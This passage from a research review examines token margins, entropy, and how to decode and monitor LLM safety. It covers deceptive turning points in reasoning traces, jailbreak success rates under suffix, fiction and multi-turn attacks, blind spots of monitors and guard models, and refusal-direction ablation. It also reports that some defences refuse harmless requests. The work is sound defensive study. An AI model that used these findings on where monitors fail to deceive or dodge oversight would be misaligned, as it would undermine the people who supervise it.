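A program can label most of these cases from the facts of the setting, such as the cards actually played, without judging the model's intentions. The researchers tested three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. They kept a situation only if the model was honest in some samples and deceptive in others, and took one honest and one deceptive trace from each. They analyzed 100,000 traces in total.

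They cut each trace after a given sentence and sampled 50 continuations to estimate the chance of deception. A deceptive commitment juncture is a sentence k that raises this chance by more than 30 percentage points:

Δₖ = P(deceptive | sentences 1 to k) − P(deceptive | sentences 1 to k − 1) > 0.3

With 50 continuations, the standard error is up to 7 points for each estimate and up to 10 points for the difference between two estimates. The threshold is therefore at least three standard errors.

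| Model | Deceptive traces with a juncture | Range across the five settings | Average position of the first juncture in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 42.2–81.8% | 66.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40.6% | 4.1–78.3% | 58.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 2.0–48.6% | 65.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 2.2–39.1% | 57.3% |

Depending on the model, 42% to 84% of the deceptive traces had no detected turning point. In the rest, the turning point came on average more than halfway through the reasoning, so a check of the opening words would have come too early.

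The highest rate, 81.8%, comes from the maze, which is the least convincing setting because any move off the shortest route counts as deceptive, even an honest mistake. Without the maze, the rates for the four models are 52%, 38%, 20% and 16%. The two lowest combinations may reflect only sampling noise. If a trace contains 14 comparisons, noise alone could produce a false juncture in up to about 2% of traces, which is as many as those combinations show.

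A trace can lack a juncture for several reasons. If the chance of deception is already above 70%, it can't rise by 30 points. The chance may also climb in smaller steps, as it did with the professor's hint. Going from 10% to certainty without a juncture takes at least three sentences. Or the outcome may not be settled until the model writes the answer, after the reasoning has ended.

The search may also have missed some junctures because it checked only 14 or 15 points per trace, while traces averaged 43 to 70 sentences, depending on the model. It first looked for the point where deception became more likely than not, then concentrated on the interval where the probability of deception rose most. In a separate check on one model, 50 continuations recovered 94.4% of the large jumps that 100 continuations had found, to within one sentence. That check covered every sentence of 100 short traces,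 so it did not test the search.

The detected junctures seem to be real decisions. Merrill and Srivastava showed people extracts that stopped just before the juncture and others that included it. The share of extracts that a majority labeled "deceptive" rose from 26.1% to 78.7% when the extract included the juncture, which suggests the sentence at the juncture usually states the decision openly.

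The limit on jumps applies to sentences as well as tokens, which is another reason to take the jumps seriously. If one sentence raises the chance of deception by 30 points, the model must have had at least a 30% chance of writing a sentence that left deception less likely. The outcome was therefore still open before the model wrote that sentence. The near-tie hypothesis depends on such moments, and they evidently occur in deceptive reasoning.

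The share of all deceptive answers that pass through an open decision may be lower than the table suggests. The researchers discarded every situation in which all of the model's samples were deceptive, and confident deception would be most common in those situations.

### From sentences to token margins

The choice between sentences can be open even if no step has a near-tie between tokens. The sentences in Merrill and Srivastava's traces average 9 to 15 words, and the model can turn towards honesty at any word. A 30% chance of turning could come from one token where the alternative had a probability of 30%, or from three tokens where the alternative had about 11% each. With two possible tokens at each step and a temperature of 1, the margin is 0.85 in the first case and 2.1 at each token in the second. None of these steps is a near-tie at a threshold of 0.5, although all are fairly uncertain.

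The sampling settings guaranteed some of that uncertainty. Merrill and Srivastava used top-p filtering at 0.9, and Macar and colleagues used 0.95. Because this filter drops the least likely tokens, new endings could branch off only where the model was somewhat uncertain, so neither study could have found a fork at a near-certain token.

Merrill and Srivastava also tried to predict junctures from the words of the trace, the model's activations and its attention patterns. On a setting the predictor hadn't seen, words performed near chance, with an AUC of 0.47 to 0.54. The final-layer activations reached 0.65 to 0.71, which fits other evidence that internal signals carry information the wording lacks. They didn't try entropy or the top-two margin. No published study seems to have measured both token margins and the results of resampling along freely written deceptive or harmful reasoning. A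 first attempt could use the traces Merrill and Srivastava released, since all four models have open weights. Computing the margins would take one pass over each trace and no new sampling.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) comes closest to combining the two measurements, though only for very short answers. The study used two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one experiment, Shkolnikov gave each model a factual record, such as an equipment log, and a yes-or-no question about it, then recorded the model's preference between the true and false answers before sampling one.

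The sampling filter left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false, including some where the true answer was more probable. If two answers share all the probability and the false one has 20%, the margin is 1.4, so an unlucky draw can produce a false statement even when the two probabilities aren't especially close. In the other cases, the filter made a false answer impossible whenever the true one was more probable, so here too the link between false answers and uncertainty comes partly from the decoding rule.

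In a further experiment, Shkolnikov told the models to choose one of ten numbered options secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which one they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. But once a sampled option was in the text, the models' later answers matched it in about 99% of cases. The near-tie hypothesis assumes the same mechanism, in which an arbitrary draw fixes what the model goes on to write. However, the experiment involved no refusal or lie, and the prompt invited an arbitrary choice.

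## Trials of monitors that read token scores

Resampling finds forks by generating thousands of alternative endings, which is too slow for a system that answers users in real time. A practical monitor has to warn while the model is still writing, preferably using numbers the model has already computed. The top-two margin is an obvious candidate, but no published trial seems to have used it to trigger a safety check. Researchers have instead tested monitors that use other scores or the text itself.

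### The alarm load of a margin monitor

The simplest monitor would raise an alarm whenever the top-two margin falls below a threshold. The next table applies the rates Chu and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B to a 500-token answer.

| Threshold | Steps below it | Alarms in 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.14% | 21 |
| 1 | 7.41% | 37 |
| 2 | 11.75% | 59 |
| 4 | 18.56% | 93 |

At a threshold of 4, a monitor raises an alarm about every five tokens, and almost all would be about wording. Even a monitor that reacted only to exact ties would be noisy. *Vega-Fafnir* found exact ties at 1.5% of positions, which is seven or eight per 500 tokens, because its 16-bit number format rounds many close scores to the same value.

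If one answer in 1,000 turned harmful, and every harmful answer began at a near-tie, the monitor would still raise about 93,000 alarms at a threshold of 4 for each one that marked the start of a harmful answer. It therefore needs a second stage that can tell whether the choice between the leading tokens would affect how safely the answer ends.

Resampling could do this, but sampling ten endings from each of the top two tokens at 93 steps, with an average of 250 tokens left to write, would generate 465,000 tokens for a single answer. A classifier would need less compute but would have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly confirmed 1% of alarms, and its errors were independent, it would flag 61% of harmless answers. To flag fewer than 1% of them, it could wrongly confirm only about one alarm in 9,300.

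Chu and colleagues' monitor avoids this problem because it aims only to make text reproducible, so the token it recomputes is correct by definition, whereas a safety monitor has no such reference answer. Even for reproducibility, checking only low-margin steps isn't always faster than checking every step. On Llama-3.1-8B, checking only low-margin steps added 29% to the running time, compared with 65% for checking every step. On the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, where close scores are more common, it added 84.5%, compared with 72%.

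### Stopping an answer that shows no sign of refusal

Park and colleagues tested a rule that uses their averaged refusal margin. If the refusal average doesn't lead at any of the first five tokens, the system stops the answer and gives a standard refusal instead. On their 720 jailbreak attempts, the rule reduced the attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%.

| Attack (240 attempts each) | Harmful answers without the rule | Harmful answers with the rule |
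|---|---|---|
| Fictional template | 139 (57.9%) | 8 (3.3%) |
| Optimised suffix | 105 (43.8%) | 45 (18.8%) |
| Multi-turn conversation | 41 (17.1%) | 41 (17.1%) |

The rule stopped none of the 41 harmful answers that multi-turn attacks produced across the four models, so in every one the refusal average must have led at least once within five tokens. It also stopped only 2 of the 34 harmful answers that the suffix attack produced on Mistral.

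Park and colleagues call the rule a probe of their signal and don't propose it as a complete defence. They tested it on the same answers they had used to show that the first five tokens help predict the outcome, so the fall in attack success doesn't independently confirm that finding.

The rule stopped 191 of the 285 harmful answers, or 67%. It stopped none of the plain harmless requests, but it stopped 46.0% of the harmless requests that the researchers put into the same formats as the attacks. Much of what the rule detects therefore seems to be the format. Few ordinary users write prompts that end in an optimised suffix, but some do write nested fiction or hold long conversations.

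A more selective version of the rule stopped an answer only if the margin before the first token also favored compliance by less than 6.3 logits. False stops on harmless requests in attack format fell to 12.6%, but the rule reduced attack success by 17.1 percentage points instead of 26.5. This version caught about 43% of harmful answers.

Results for individual models varied widely around the average. False stops fell to zero for Gemma and Qwen and to 6.1% for Llama, but only from 45.6% to 44.4% for Mistral. Mistral's starting margins for harmless requests averaged between 3.1 and 5.3 in favor of compliance, so most fell below the cut-off and the new condition rarely prevented false stops. Qwen's starting margins, by contrast, averaged above 7 even for harmful requests, and the reduction in its attack success rate shrank from 40.6 points to 16.1. A separate cut-off for each model would probably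 work better.

### Why plain harmless answers pass

Park and colleagues report that, in a separate check, the rule stopped no plain harmless requests. This is odd, since helpful answers to harmless questions should show no signs of refusal, and one would therefore expect the rule to stop most of them. Neither the main text nor the appendix on the rule explains the result.

Their other measurements suggest a possible reason. Because zero on the averaged margin doesn't mark a tie, the refusal average can be higher even when the model has almost no chance of refusing. For harmless requests in the suffix format, it was higher by 0.5 to 0.6 logits, averaged over the whole answer, in three of the four models. Park and colleagues attribute such patterns to the prompt's format. Plain questions may behave similarly, with entries such as "Tutorial" and "Step 1" scoring so low in ordinary sentences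 that the refusal average is soon higher.

If so, the rule avoids flagging harmless answers only because of where the word lists happen to set the margin's zero point, and changing the lists could make it flag them. When Park and colleagues varied the lists on Llama, a longer compliance list moved the average margin over the whole answer from 1.4 in favor of refusal to 0.5 in favor of compliance. A rule that depends on which side scores higher would then have needed recalibration.

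### Access to the scores and dependence on language

The rule needs the logits of every word on both lists, so the few top tokens that some services return aren't enough. When Park and colleagues used only the top 20 tokens, the margin had the same sign as the full version at just 52–58% of steps, barely better than chance. Keeping the top 200 helped for two attacks (correlations of 0.47 and 0.39 with the full margin) but not for the suffix attack (0.04). A developer who runs the model has every logit, so this limit mainly affects outside auditors and companies that build on someone else's model.

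Both lists are in English. A Spanish refusal that opens with "Lo siento" may not raise the English refusal average, which could cause a false stop or a missed one. Park and colleagues suggest using separate lists for other languages but haven't tested this.

Word lists learned from data included topic words such as "phishing" and "rootkit". When used to score finished answers, these lists had an average AUC of about 0.93 on the kind of attack or model they were learned from, but only about 0.65 on other attacks and models. A learned list may therefore need frequent updates as attacks change.

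### Failures that produce no uncertainty

Better access wouldn't help a margin or entropy monitor to detect harmful text that the model writes with confidence. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, analysed a related problem in maths, where a model can get stuck repeating itself. They began with a monitor that adds up

Dₜ = log p(wₜ) + Hₜ

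where p(wₜ) is the probability of the token the model wrote and Hₜ is the entropy at that step. When the model samples from its own probabilities, the average of log p(wₜ) is exactly −Hₜ, so Dₜ averages zero whether the text is right or wrong. In a confident loop, both terms are also close to zero at every step, and the running total hardly moves.

On artificial token sequences, this monitor raised an alarm for 63% of healthy sequences and only 42% of confident loops. The researchers replaced it with a monitor whose score weights repeated text at 70% and sudden rises in entropy at 30%. The new monitor adds up evidence over time and raises an alarm when the score stays above a healthy baseline.

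Choosing that baseline was difficult. In the first trial on 100 maths problems with a small reasoning model, the alarm went off for 93–95% of solutions. After the researchers set the baseline from correct solutions, about 60% of alarms were for solutions that failed, compared with the 38% expected from random alarms. When alarms triggered retries, the 4-bit version's accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, but with 100 problems, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The retries also used 28% more tokens.

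A program can recognise repetition by comparing the text with itself, but recognising harm requires some judgment of what the text means. A margin monitor would also have missed the harmful letters that Jaipersaud and Creager's model chose with near certainty.

A more recent defence uses a different kind of entropy. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, measure how widely one layer of the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. They argue that the raw value is an unreliable sign of risk, since harmless prompts can spread attention widely and short malicious templates can concentrate it. They therefore compare each step with the same prompt's baseline:

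ΔH = H(recent tokens) − H(prompt) − δ

where δ is an allowance for small increases. The more ΔH stays high over successive steps, the more the system weakens the update that the layer makes to the model's activations, and it can even reverse the update.

Across seven jailbreak attacks, the defence success rate averaged 97.0% on one of the three main models and 98.4% on another. Attention entropy describes which earlier tokens the model draws on, not how close the next choice is, so these results aren't evidence about near-ties. The system also adjusts every answer to some degree, so the results don't show that the entropy signal alone could separate harmful answers from harmless ones. Dang and colleagues say the signal isn't a label of harmfulness.

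### Rolling back and trying again

Other monitors check the text directly, so they can also catch confident failures. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a guard model, a separate classifier that reads the request and the answer so far. The system holds back the latest 40 tokens from the user and checks the text after every 20. If the guard model flags the text, the system deletes the held-back tokens and the language model tries again, up to five times. In the full version, the language model replaces the deleted tokens with a short criticism of its own answer, which begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized".

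The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. In the table, quality is the share of comparisons in which the model's answer beat one from GPT-4o.

| What happens after a flag | Harmful answers | Quality | Average wait, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.3% | – | – |
| The model samples again | 10.1% | 58.3% | 66 |
| The new text starts with the apology phrase | 6.1% | 55.2% | 54 |
| The model writes a self-criticism | 4.5% | 56.0% | 57 |

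The second row is a rough test of the near-tie hypothesis. Self-criticism lowered the rate of harmful answers by 7.8 percentage points, so the guard model must have caught at least that many. Sampling again lowered it by only 2.2 points. If each failure had begun with a 50/50 choice somewhere in the deleted text, at least one of five new attempts would have taken the safe option 97% of the time.

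The effect may also be weak because the answer went wrong before the deleted tokens, or because it recovered and then turned harmful again. The 12.3% also comes from a separate pilot experiment. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most failures depend on one recent unlucky draw.

Deleting more text reduced harm more than retrying more often. With a single retry and a longer buffer, the share of harmful answers fell to about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens. With a 20-token buffer and up to 28 retries, it levelled off at around 4.5%. Harm may therefore begin well before the guard model can recognise it, although a longer buffer also leaves more room for the self-criticism. Both methods gradually lowered the quality of the answers, and every user must wait for the buffer to fill before seeing the first word.

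Intervening only when the monitor raised a flag preserved answer quality. The researchers also tried contrastive decoding, which subtracts the logits of a model without safety training from those of the main model. At full strength on every token, it reduced harmful answers to 6.6%, but almost none of the answers could compete with GPT-4o's. When it was used only after a flag, 4.6% of answers were harmful and the quality score was 49.6%.

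### Asking the model again partway through

A separate guard model may be unnecessary if the main model can judge its own text. Models learn to refuse right after the fixed formatting tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, so Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, inserted these tokens again in the middle of an answer.

Two versions were tested. In the first, the system makes a temporary copy of the conversation at regular intervals, inserts the tokens and lets the model write up to 20 more. If a refusal appears, the system stops the real answer; otherwise, it discards the copy and continues. The second version applies a linear classifier, trained on harmful and harmless conversations, to the model's activations at the inserted tokens, and generates no extra text.

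The next table shows results for Gemma-2-9B when the researchers supplied the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The last column shows false alarms on harmless questions that contain alarming words. For the monitors, this column includes flagged answers but not the model's own refusals.

| Method | Harmful answers stopped, across four test sets | Harmless questions refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
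| The model alone | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Inserted tokens, then a short continuation | 79–94% | 6.2% |
| Inserted tokens, then the classifier | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |
| Separate guard model (Granite Guardian) | 96–99.6% | 8.6% |

On seven ordinary benchmarks, the first version flagged at most 0.6% of answers and the second at most 1.8%. The classifier also reduced the average success rate of four jailbreak attacks on Gemma from over 50% to 2%.

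On its own, the model almost never refused within the next 50 tokens, but it usually refused at the same point when the formatting tokens were inserted. Its ordinary next-token choices are therefore weak evidence of whether it can recognise the text as harmful. In every model family tested, a classifier using the model's activations was also more accurate at the inserted tokens than at the last token of the answer. However, a deliberately misaligned GPT model wrote the 500 tokens, so they may differ from what Gemma would write after a jailbreak.

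Each check with the classifier takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the answer is, while a guard model of similar size took nearly 500 milliseconds on a 10,000-token answer. The classifier needs access to activations. The first version, which inserts tokens, doesn't, and Zhang and colleagues used it on Claude Sonnet 4. Given 100 harmful tokens, the model refused less than 25% of the time by itself, but with the inserted tokens it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. In either version, a user may see some harmful text before the next check unless the system also holds tokens back.

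### A token that serves as an alarm

In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to predict a special "red flag" token whenever the text was harmful or about to become so, so that the token's score could serve as an alarm. The training aimed to raise the flag's probability in harmful answers, keep the text after a flag as it would otherwise have been, and leave harmless answers unchanged.

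The system raises an alarm when the flag's probability exceeds 0.1% in Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5, or 1% in Mistral, even if the model doesn't write the flag. At 0.1%, the log-odds against the flag are 6.9, so this monitor works far from a near-tie. The score is useful because training has given the flag token a meaning related to safety, which the gap between two arbitrary words doesn't have.

The researchers counted a refusal or a flag as a successful defence. On 159 harmful requests, the method stopped nearly every attack that supplied the start of a harmful answer or sampled up to 16 answers. Scores on general-knowledge and reasoning benchmarks stayed almost the same. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more harmful answers but also flags more harmless ones, so each model needs its own setting.

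Attackers with full access to the model could defeat the method. Removing the refusal direction from the activations also stopped the flag from working in Mistral and Phi-3.5, though not in Llama. Such attackers could ignore the flag anyway, so the method is useful only where the developer controls what reaches the user. It relies on training examples that cover the relevant kinds of harm.

Reading the flag's probability adds almost no computation, and the checks in *Any-Depth Alignment* require little enough to run on a schedule. In its jailbreak tests, the system checked every 25 tokens, or 20 times in a 500-token answer. A near-tie trigger would run 21 checks at a threshold of 0.5 and 93 at a threshold of 4. It would save no computation over a fixed schedule, so it would be worth using only if it caught harmful turns earlier or more reliably.

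## Trials of decoding and training that change the margins

A developer can try to make close choices rarer, instead of monitoring them, by changing the token scores in training or while the model writes. Some methods widen the lead of whichever token is ahead, while others raise only the scores of refusals. The difference matters because a wide margin makes a harmful choice just as stable as a safe one.

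### A penalty on small margins

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained models purely to be decisive. They wanted rounding errors to flip fewer tokens, without the slower software that fixes the order of additions. To the ordinary training loss, they added a penalty on small top-two margins:

L = L_CE + λ · max(0, m − (ℓ₍₁₎ − ℓ₍₂₎))

L_CE is the ordinary loss, and λ, the weight of the penalty, is set to 1. The penalty is a hinge loss that is zero when the margin is at least m. With m = 1.5, a step with a margin of 0.2 adds 1.3 to the loss, and a step with a margin of 2 adds nothing.

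To choose m, they measured how much batching shifts the margin and doubled the 99.9th percentile of those shifts, Q. The doubling follows the reasoning behind the 2e bound. But Q already measures the change in the gap between the top two logits, so a margin of Q should exceed nearly all the shifts, and the extra Q is a safety allowance. In five of eight models, 2Q removed the most small margins per unit of lost predictive quality of the sizes they tried.

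In the main test, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on school maths problems with and without the penalty.

| Target margin m | Token flips | Median margin at the flips | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 197 | 0.125 | 35.9% |
| 0.375 | 177 | 0.125 | 34.7% |
| 0.75 | 139 | 0.125 | 33.5% |
| 1.5 | 128 | 0.125 | 33.1% |

At the largest setting, token flips fell by 35%. The share of answers that differed between single and batched runs fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points, but only the 2.9-point drop was statistically significant.

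The remaining flips happened at the same margins as before because training doesn't affect the hardware. Q was 0.75 both before and after training. The penalty makes small margins rarer but doesn't eliminate them, and a step with a margin of 0.125 is still as easy to flip as before. Not all margins grew. The 5th percentile rose from 0.375 to 0.5, but the 95th fell from 13.9 to 12.0. The benefit also didn't carry over from maths to code.

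### Decisive in which direction?

The hinge formula does not depend on whether a token is safe. Suppose a jailbreak leaves "Sure" ahead of "Sorry" by 0.2. With two candidates at temperature 1, the model refuses 45% of the time. If training widens the margin to 1.5, it refuses only 18% of the time. For a request where "Sorry" is ahead by 0.2, the same change lowers the chance of complying from 45% to 18%. If both kinds of request are equally common, the model complies half the time before and after. Under greedy decoding, its choices stay the same, except for the rare ones that rounding would have flipped.

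In an earlier version, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty penalised small gaps between the target token and its best competitor, which is similar to applying the penalty to the token that should win. When the target ranked third or seventh, the penalty raised its score towards the top-ranked token's and created new near-ties. The median margin fell from 1.125 to 0.625.

The same could happen with a safety penalty. If a harmful token leads by 4, training has to shrink that lead to zero before the model favors refusing, so stopping too early could turn a confident harmful choice into a near-tie. The model would then refuse about half the time, which is an improvement, but the number of near-ties would rise, which would look like a setback.

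### Rewarding confident answers

*Safety Instincts* also trains for decisiveness without labelling any answer as safe. The model writes four answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward is its mean entropy with the sign reversed:

rᵢ = −H̄(oᵢ | q)

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the four rewards) / (their standard deviation)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose three answers are refusals with an entropy of 0.48 each and one is harmful with an entropy of 1.16, values close to the averages for Llama-3.1-8B. Each refusal then gets an A of about +0.6, and the harmful answer gets about −1.7. The signal comes from the entropy gap between refusals and harmful answers, so the method needs a model that already refuses at least sometimes. If all four answers are harmful, the one with the lowest entropy gets a positive A, and training reinforces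 it.

The four models in *Safety Instincts* did refuse often enough. The paper tested them against 20 jailbreak methods. Rewarding low entropy raised Llama-3.1-8B's defence rate, the share of attempts it withstood, from 84.3% to 99.1%, and the other three models reached 98.7% to 100%. Rewarding high entropy lowered Llama's rate to 72.1%, while random rewards left it at 85.2%, so the direction of the reward matters.

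This doesn't show that confidence itself makes a model safe, since a reward for formulaic text would also favor stock refusals. The training prompts also came from a safety dataset, where refusing is often appropriate. The method needs no labels for individual answers, but the choice of prompts supplies some of the information that labels would.

The main drawback is that longer training made the models more likely to refuse harmless questions, so the researchers stopped after 30 steps. A second setting limits how far the model may drift from its original behavior. Loosening it raised Llama's defence rate to 99.7%, but a general reasoning score fell by 5.6 points and a coding score by 3.7. Tightening it too much kept the defence rate down to 93.6%. The Qwen models remained more vulnerable to a random-search attack tailored to each model, withstanding 71–89% of attempts.

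*Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) reports a similar change in reasoning models. Its training method, Safe Trigger, teaches a model to analyse the safety of a request. The researchers compared the entropy of the final answer's first token across several training methods, using only cases where every method produced a safe answer. Entropy was lowest and most concentrated with Safe Trigger, and a version with additional preference training came closest to zero. The trained models therefore begin their refusals more decisively. The comparison leaves out harmful answers, so it can't show whether those also became more decisive.

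### SafeDecoding

Developers can also make refusals more likely without retraining the model that serves users. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known early method in *SafeDecoding*. They noticed that when a jailbreak succeeded on Vicuna-7B, "Sure" was by far the most likely first token, so the choice wasn't close to a tie. But "I", "Sorry" and "As", which can begin a refusal, were still among the likelier candidates.

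The method needs a second model, called the expert. To make it, Xu and colleagues asked the original model 36 harmful questions, kept the answers that GPT-4 judged to be proper refusals, and trained a copy of the model on them. The two models then write the start of each answer together.

1. Both models rank their candidate tokens. The system takes equally long lists from the top of each ranking, just long enough to share a minimum number of tokens, and keeps only the shared ones.
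2. It gives each shared token x a new score, P(x) = p(x) + α · [p_expert(x) − p(x)], and rescales the scores to add up to one.
3. It chooses a token by any ordinary decoding method. After the first few tokens, the original model continues alone.

On a harmless question, the two models mostly agree, so the bracket is close to zero and the probabilities change little. On a jailbreak, the bracket is positive for refusal words and negative for compliant ones. In the invented example below, the original model gives "Sure" 90% and "Sorry" 2%, while the expert gives "Sure" 5% and "Sorry" 90%.

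| α | Score of "Sure" | Score of "Sorry" | Refusal margin at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.02 | −3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.46 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.72 | +1.2 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.90 | +2.9 |

The intervention turns a confident harmful choice into a confident refusal. The near-tie at around α = 0.5 occurs only because of the intervention, so a method that acts only on near-ties would not have changed this answer.

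### One forced token

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, reduced the intervention to a single token. They collected a model's refusals to harmful questions and counted how often each token came first. For any new request, the system draws the first token of the answer according to those frequencies, and the model writes the rest as usual.

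In practice the drawn token is nearly always "I". It began about 87% of refusals by Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, and all the refusals collected from Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.0.

Gu and colleagues compared this with SafeDecoding on eight jailbreaks. The table shows their averaged results. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase.

| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | One forced token |
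|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 78.5% | 14.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% | 29.3% | 15.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 11.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

Phrase matching can count a harmful answer as a refusal if it opens politely, but two people checked 50 answers per model that had been labeled harmless and found no such case. SafeDecoding did not work on Gemma-2-9B, where it often produced an empty answer. Neither SafeDecoding nor the forced token worked reliably against every attack. One jailbreak that nests the request inside another task still succeeded on Vicuna 98% of the time with SafeDecoding and 46% with the forced token.

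On Vicuna, forcing one word lowered attack success by about 70 percentage points, even though that word can just as easily begin "I can help with that". This is good evidence that the choice of first token often changes whether the model complies. It is little evidence about near-ties, because the system forces the token regardless of the margin, and in Xu and colleagues' Vicuna example the compliant opening had a clear lead.

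The forced token also affects harmless requests. On 250 safe questions chosen to sound alarming, refusals rose from 12.0% to 20.8% for Gemma and from 2% to 4% for Qwen. Qwen's score on a coding test fell from 72% to 63%, even after the researchers removed the extra opening sentence, but its maths score didn't change. The forced token barely changed Llama 2's average rating for answer quality, which went from 4.1 to 4.05 out of 5, whereas SafeDecoding lowered it to 3.6.

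### Protecting refusal words during fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a chat model on their own data, which can wear away its refusals even when the data are harmless. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, tried to prevent this by holding a few logits in place. Their safety token regularisation adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

L = L_CE + λ · (1/T) Σₜ Σₖ (ℓₜₖ,original − ℓₜₖ,tuned)²

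Here t indexes the T tokens of a training example, and k indexes the protected words, which were "I", "cannot" and "can't". The penalty grows with the square of how far a protected word's logit moves.

Bach and Tran first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions. The share of harmful answers rose from zero to between 24% and 32%, depending on how many weights they trained, but stayed between 0% and 3% when they used a penalty to protect only "I". They then fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. The share for Llama 2 rose to 62.3% without the penalty and stayed at zero with it. For Llama-3-8B, the share was 47.3% without the penalty, 13.5% when they protected "I", and 4.0% when they protected both "I" and "cannot".

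It is a little surprising that this works, because the penalty doesn't act on the refusal margin. If the logit for "cannot" stays at 12 while the logit for "Sure" rises from 8 to 15, the penalty is zero but the margin falls from +4 to −3. Conversely, adding 3 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds 9 to the penalty for each protected word.

The penalty may work by keeping the whole model closer to its original state, since it also improved results unrelated to refusing. When Bach and Tran trained larger numbers of weights on common-sense questions, ordinary fine-tuning became unstable and averaged 51–55% accuracy, compared with 68–71% with the penalty. Protecting three ordinary words instead would show how much of the safety benefit is specific to refusal words.

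In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) chose which tokens to protect by comparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model on the same refusals. They took the 50 tokens whose probability rose most, on average, from the base model to the instruct model. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "assistant", but also "or" and a comma.

To test whether these tokens matter, they changed the tokens' logits at every step while the model answered harmful prompts.

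| Change | Attack success, the 50 safety tokens | Attack success, 50 random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Add 5 to each logit | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Ban the tokens | 41.5% | 34.0% |

The first intervention is drastic, since adding 5 to a logit multiplies the token's odds against any unchanged token by 148. An answer full of commas and "or" might be safe only because it makes no sense. Random tokens are a weak control for this, because most are so unlikely that adding 5 to their logits still leaves them unlikely to be chosen. The ban is more informative. With all 50 tokens unavailable, the model still avoided a harmful answer in 58.5% of cases, so its safety doesn't depend on those tokens as heavily as the researchers suggest.

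Their training method, PACT, keeps the model's probabilities for the 50 tokens close to those of the original model, with more weight on the tokens whose probabilities safety training had raised most. Harmful training examples complicate this, because the original model also becomes less likely to refuse when its input contains a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer. PACT therefore blends in a second set of predictions, which the original model makes without the request in its input.

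Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tasks, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. The next table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The original model's rate was 7%.

| Task | Attack success, ordinary fine-tuning | Attack success, PACT | Task accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Task accuracy, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 94.5% | 29.5% | 81.7% | 80.9% |
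| Film reviews | 95.0% | 20.5% | 95.9% | 92.8% |
| News topics | 95.0% | 13.5% | 89.9% | 89.1% |

PACT prevented most of the damage with a small loss of accuracy, but the choice of tokens contributed less than the paper's title suggests. On the news task, a version that constrained the whole vocabulary had a HarmBench attack success rate of 73.0%. Constraining just the 50 chosen tokens lowered the rate only to 69.0%, and weighting them lowered it to 51.5%. Blending in the predictions made without the request then lowered it to 10.5%. Finally, weakening the blending later in the answer raised the rate slightly, to 13.5%, but improved accuracy.

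When the news data contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning hardly affected safety. PACT lowered attack success from 8% to 6% but also lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. A method that protects refusal words could well increase refusals of harmless requests, but the researchers didn't measure these.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

Both of those methods preserve the refusals a model already has. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, instead trained models to refuse when the usual internal signal is missing. During training, they repeatedly removed the refusal direction r̂ from the activations h:

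h′ = h − Q · M · r̂(r̂ᵀh)

Q is randomly set to 1 or 0 for each layer, and M is randomly set to 1 or 0 for each token within a layer. When Q and M each have a 50% chance of being 1, the direction disappears at about a quarter of all layer-token combinations. Some training examples also began with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model had to refuse. The model therefore practised refusing from states in which it would normally comply.

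In Llama-3-8B, the success rate of an attack that starts the model's answer for it fell from 86.8% to 0.4%. The training on harmful openings alone lowered the rate to 3.0%. Removing the refusal direction helped more against other attacks, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

| Removal probability | Success of a code-based attack | Success of an optimised suffix | Harmless requests refused |
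|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | 50% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 34% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 22% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 2% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 2% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0% | 49.5% |

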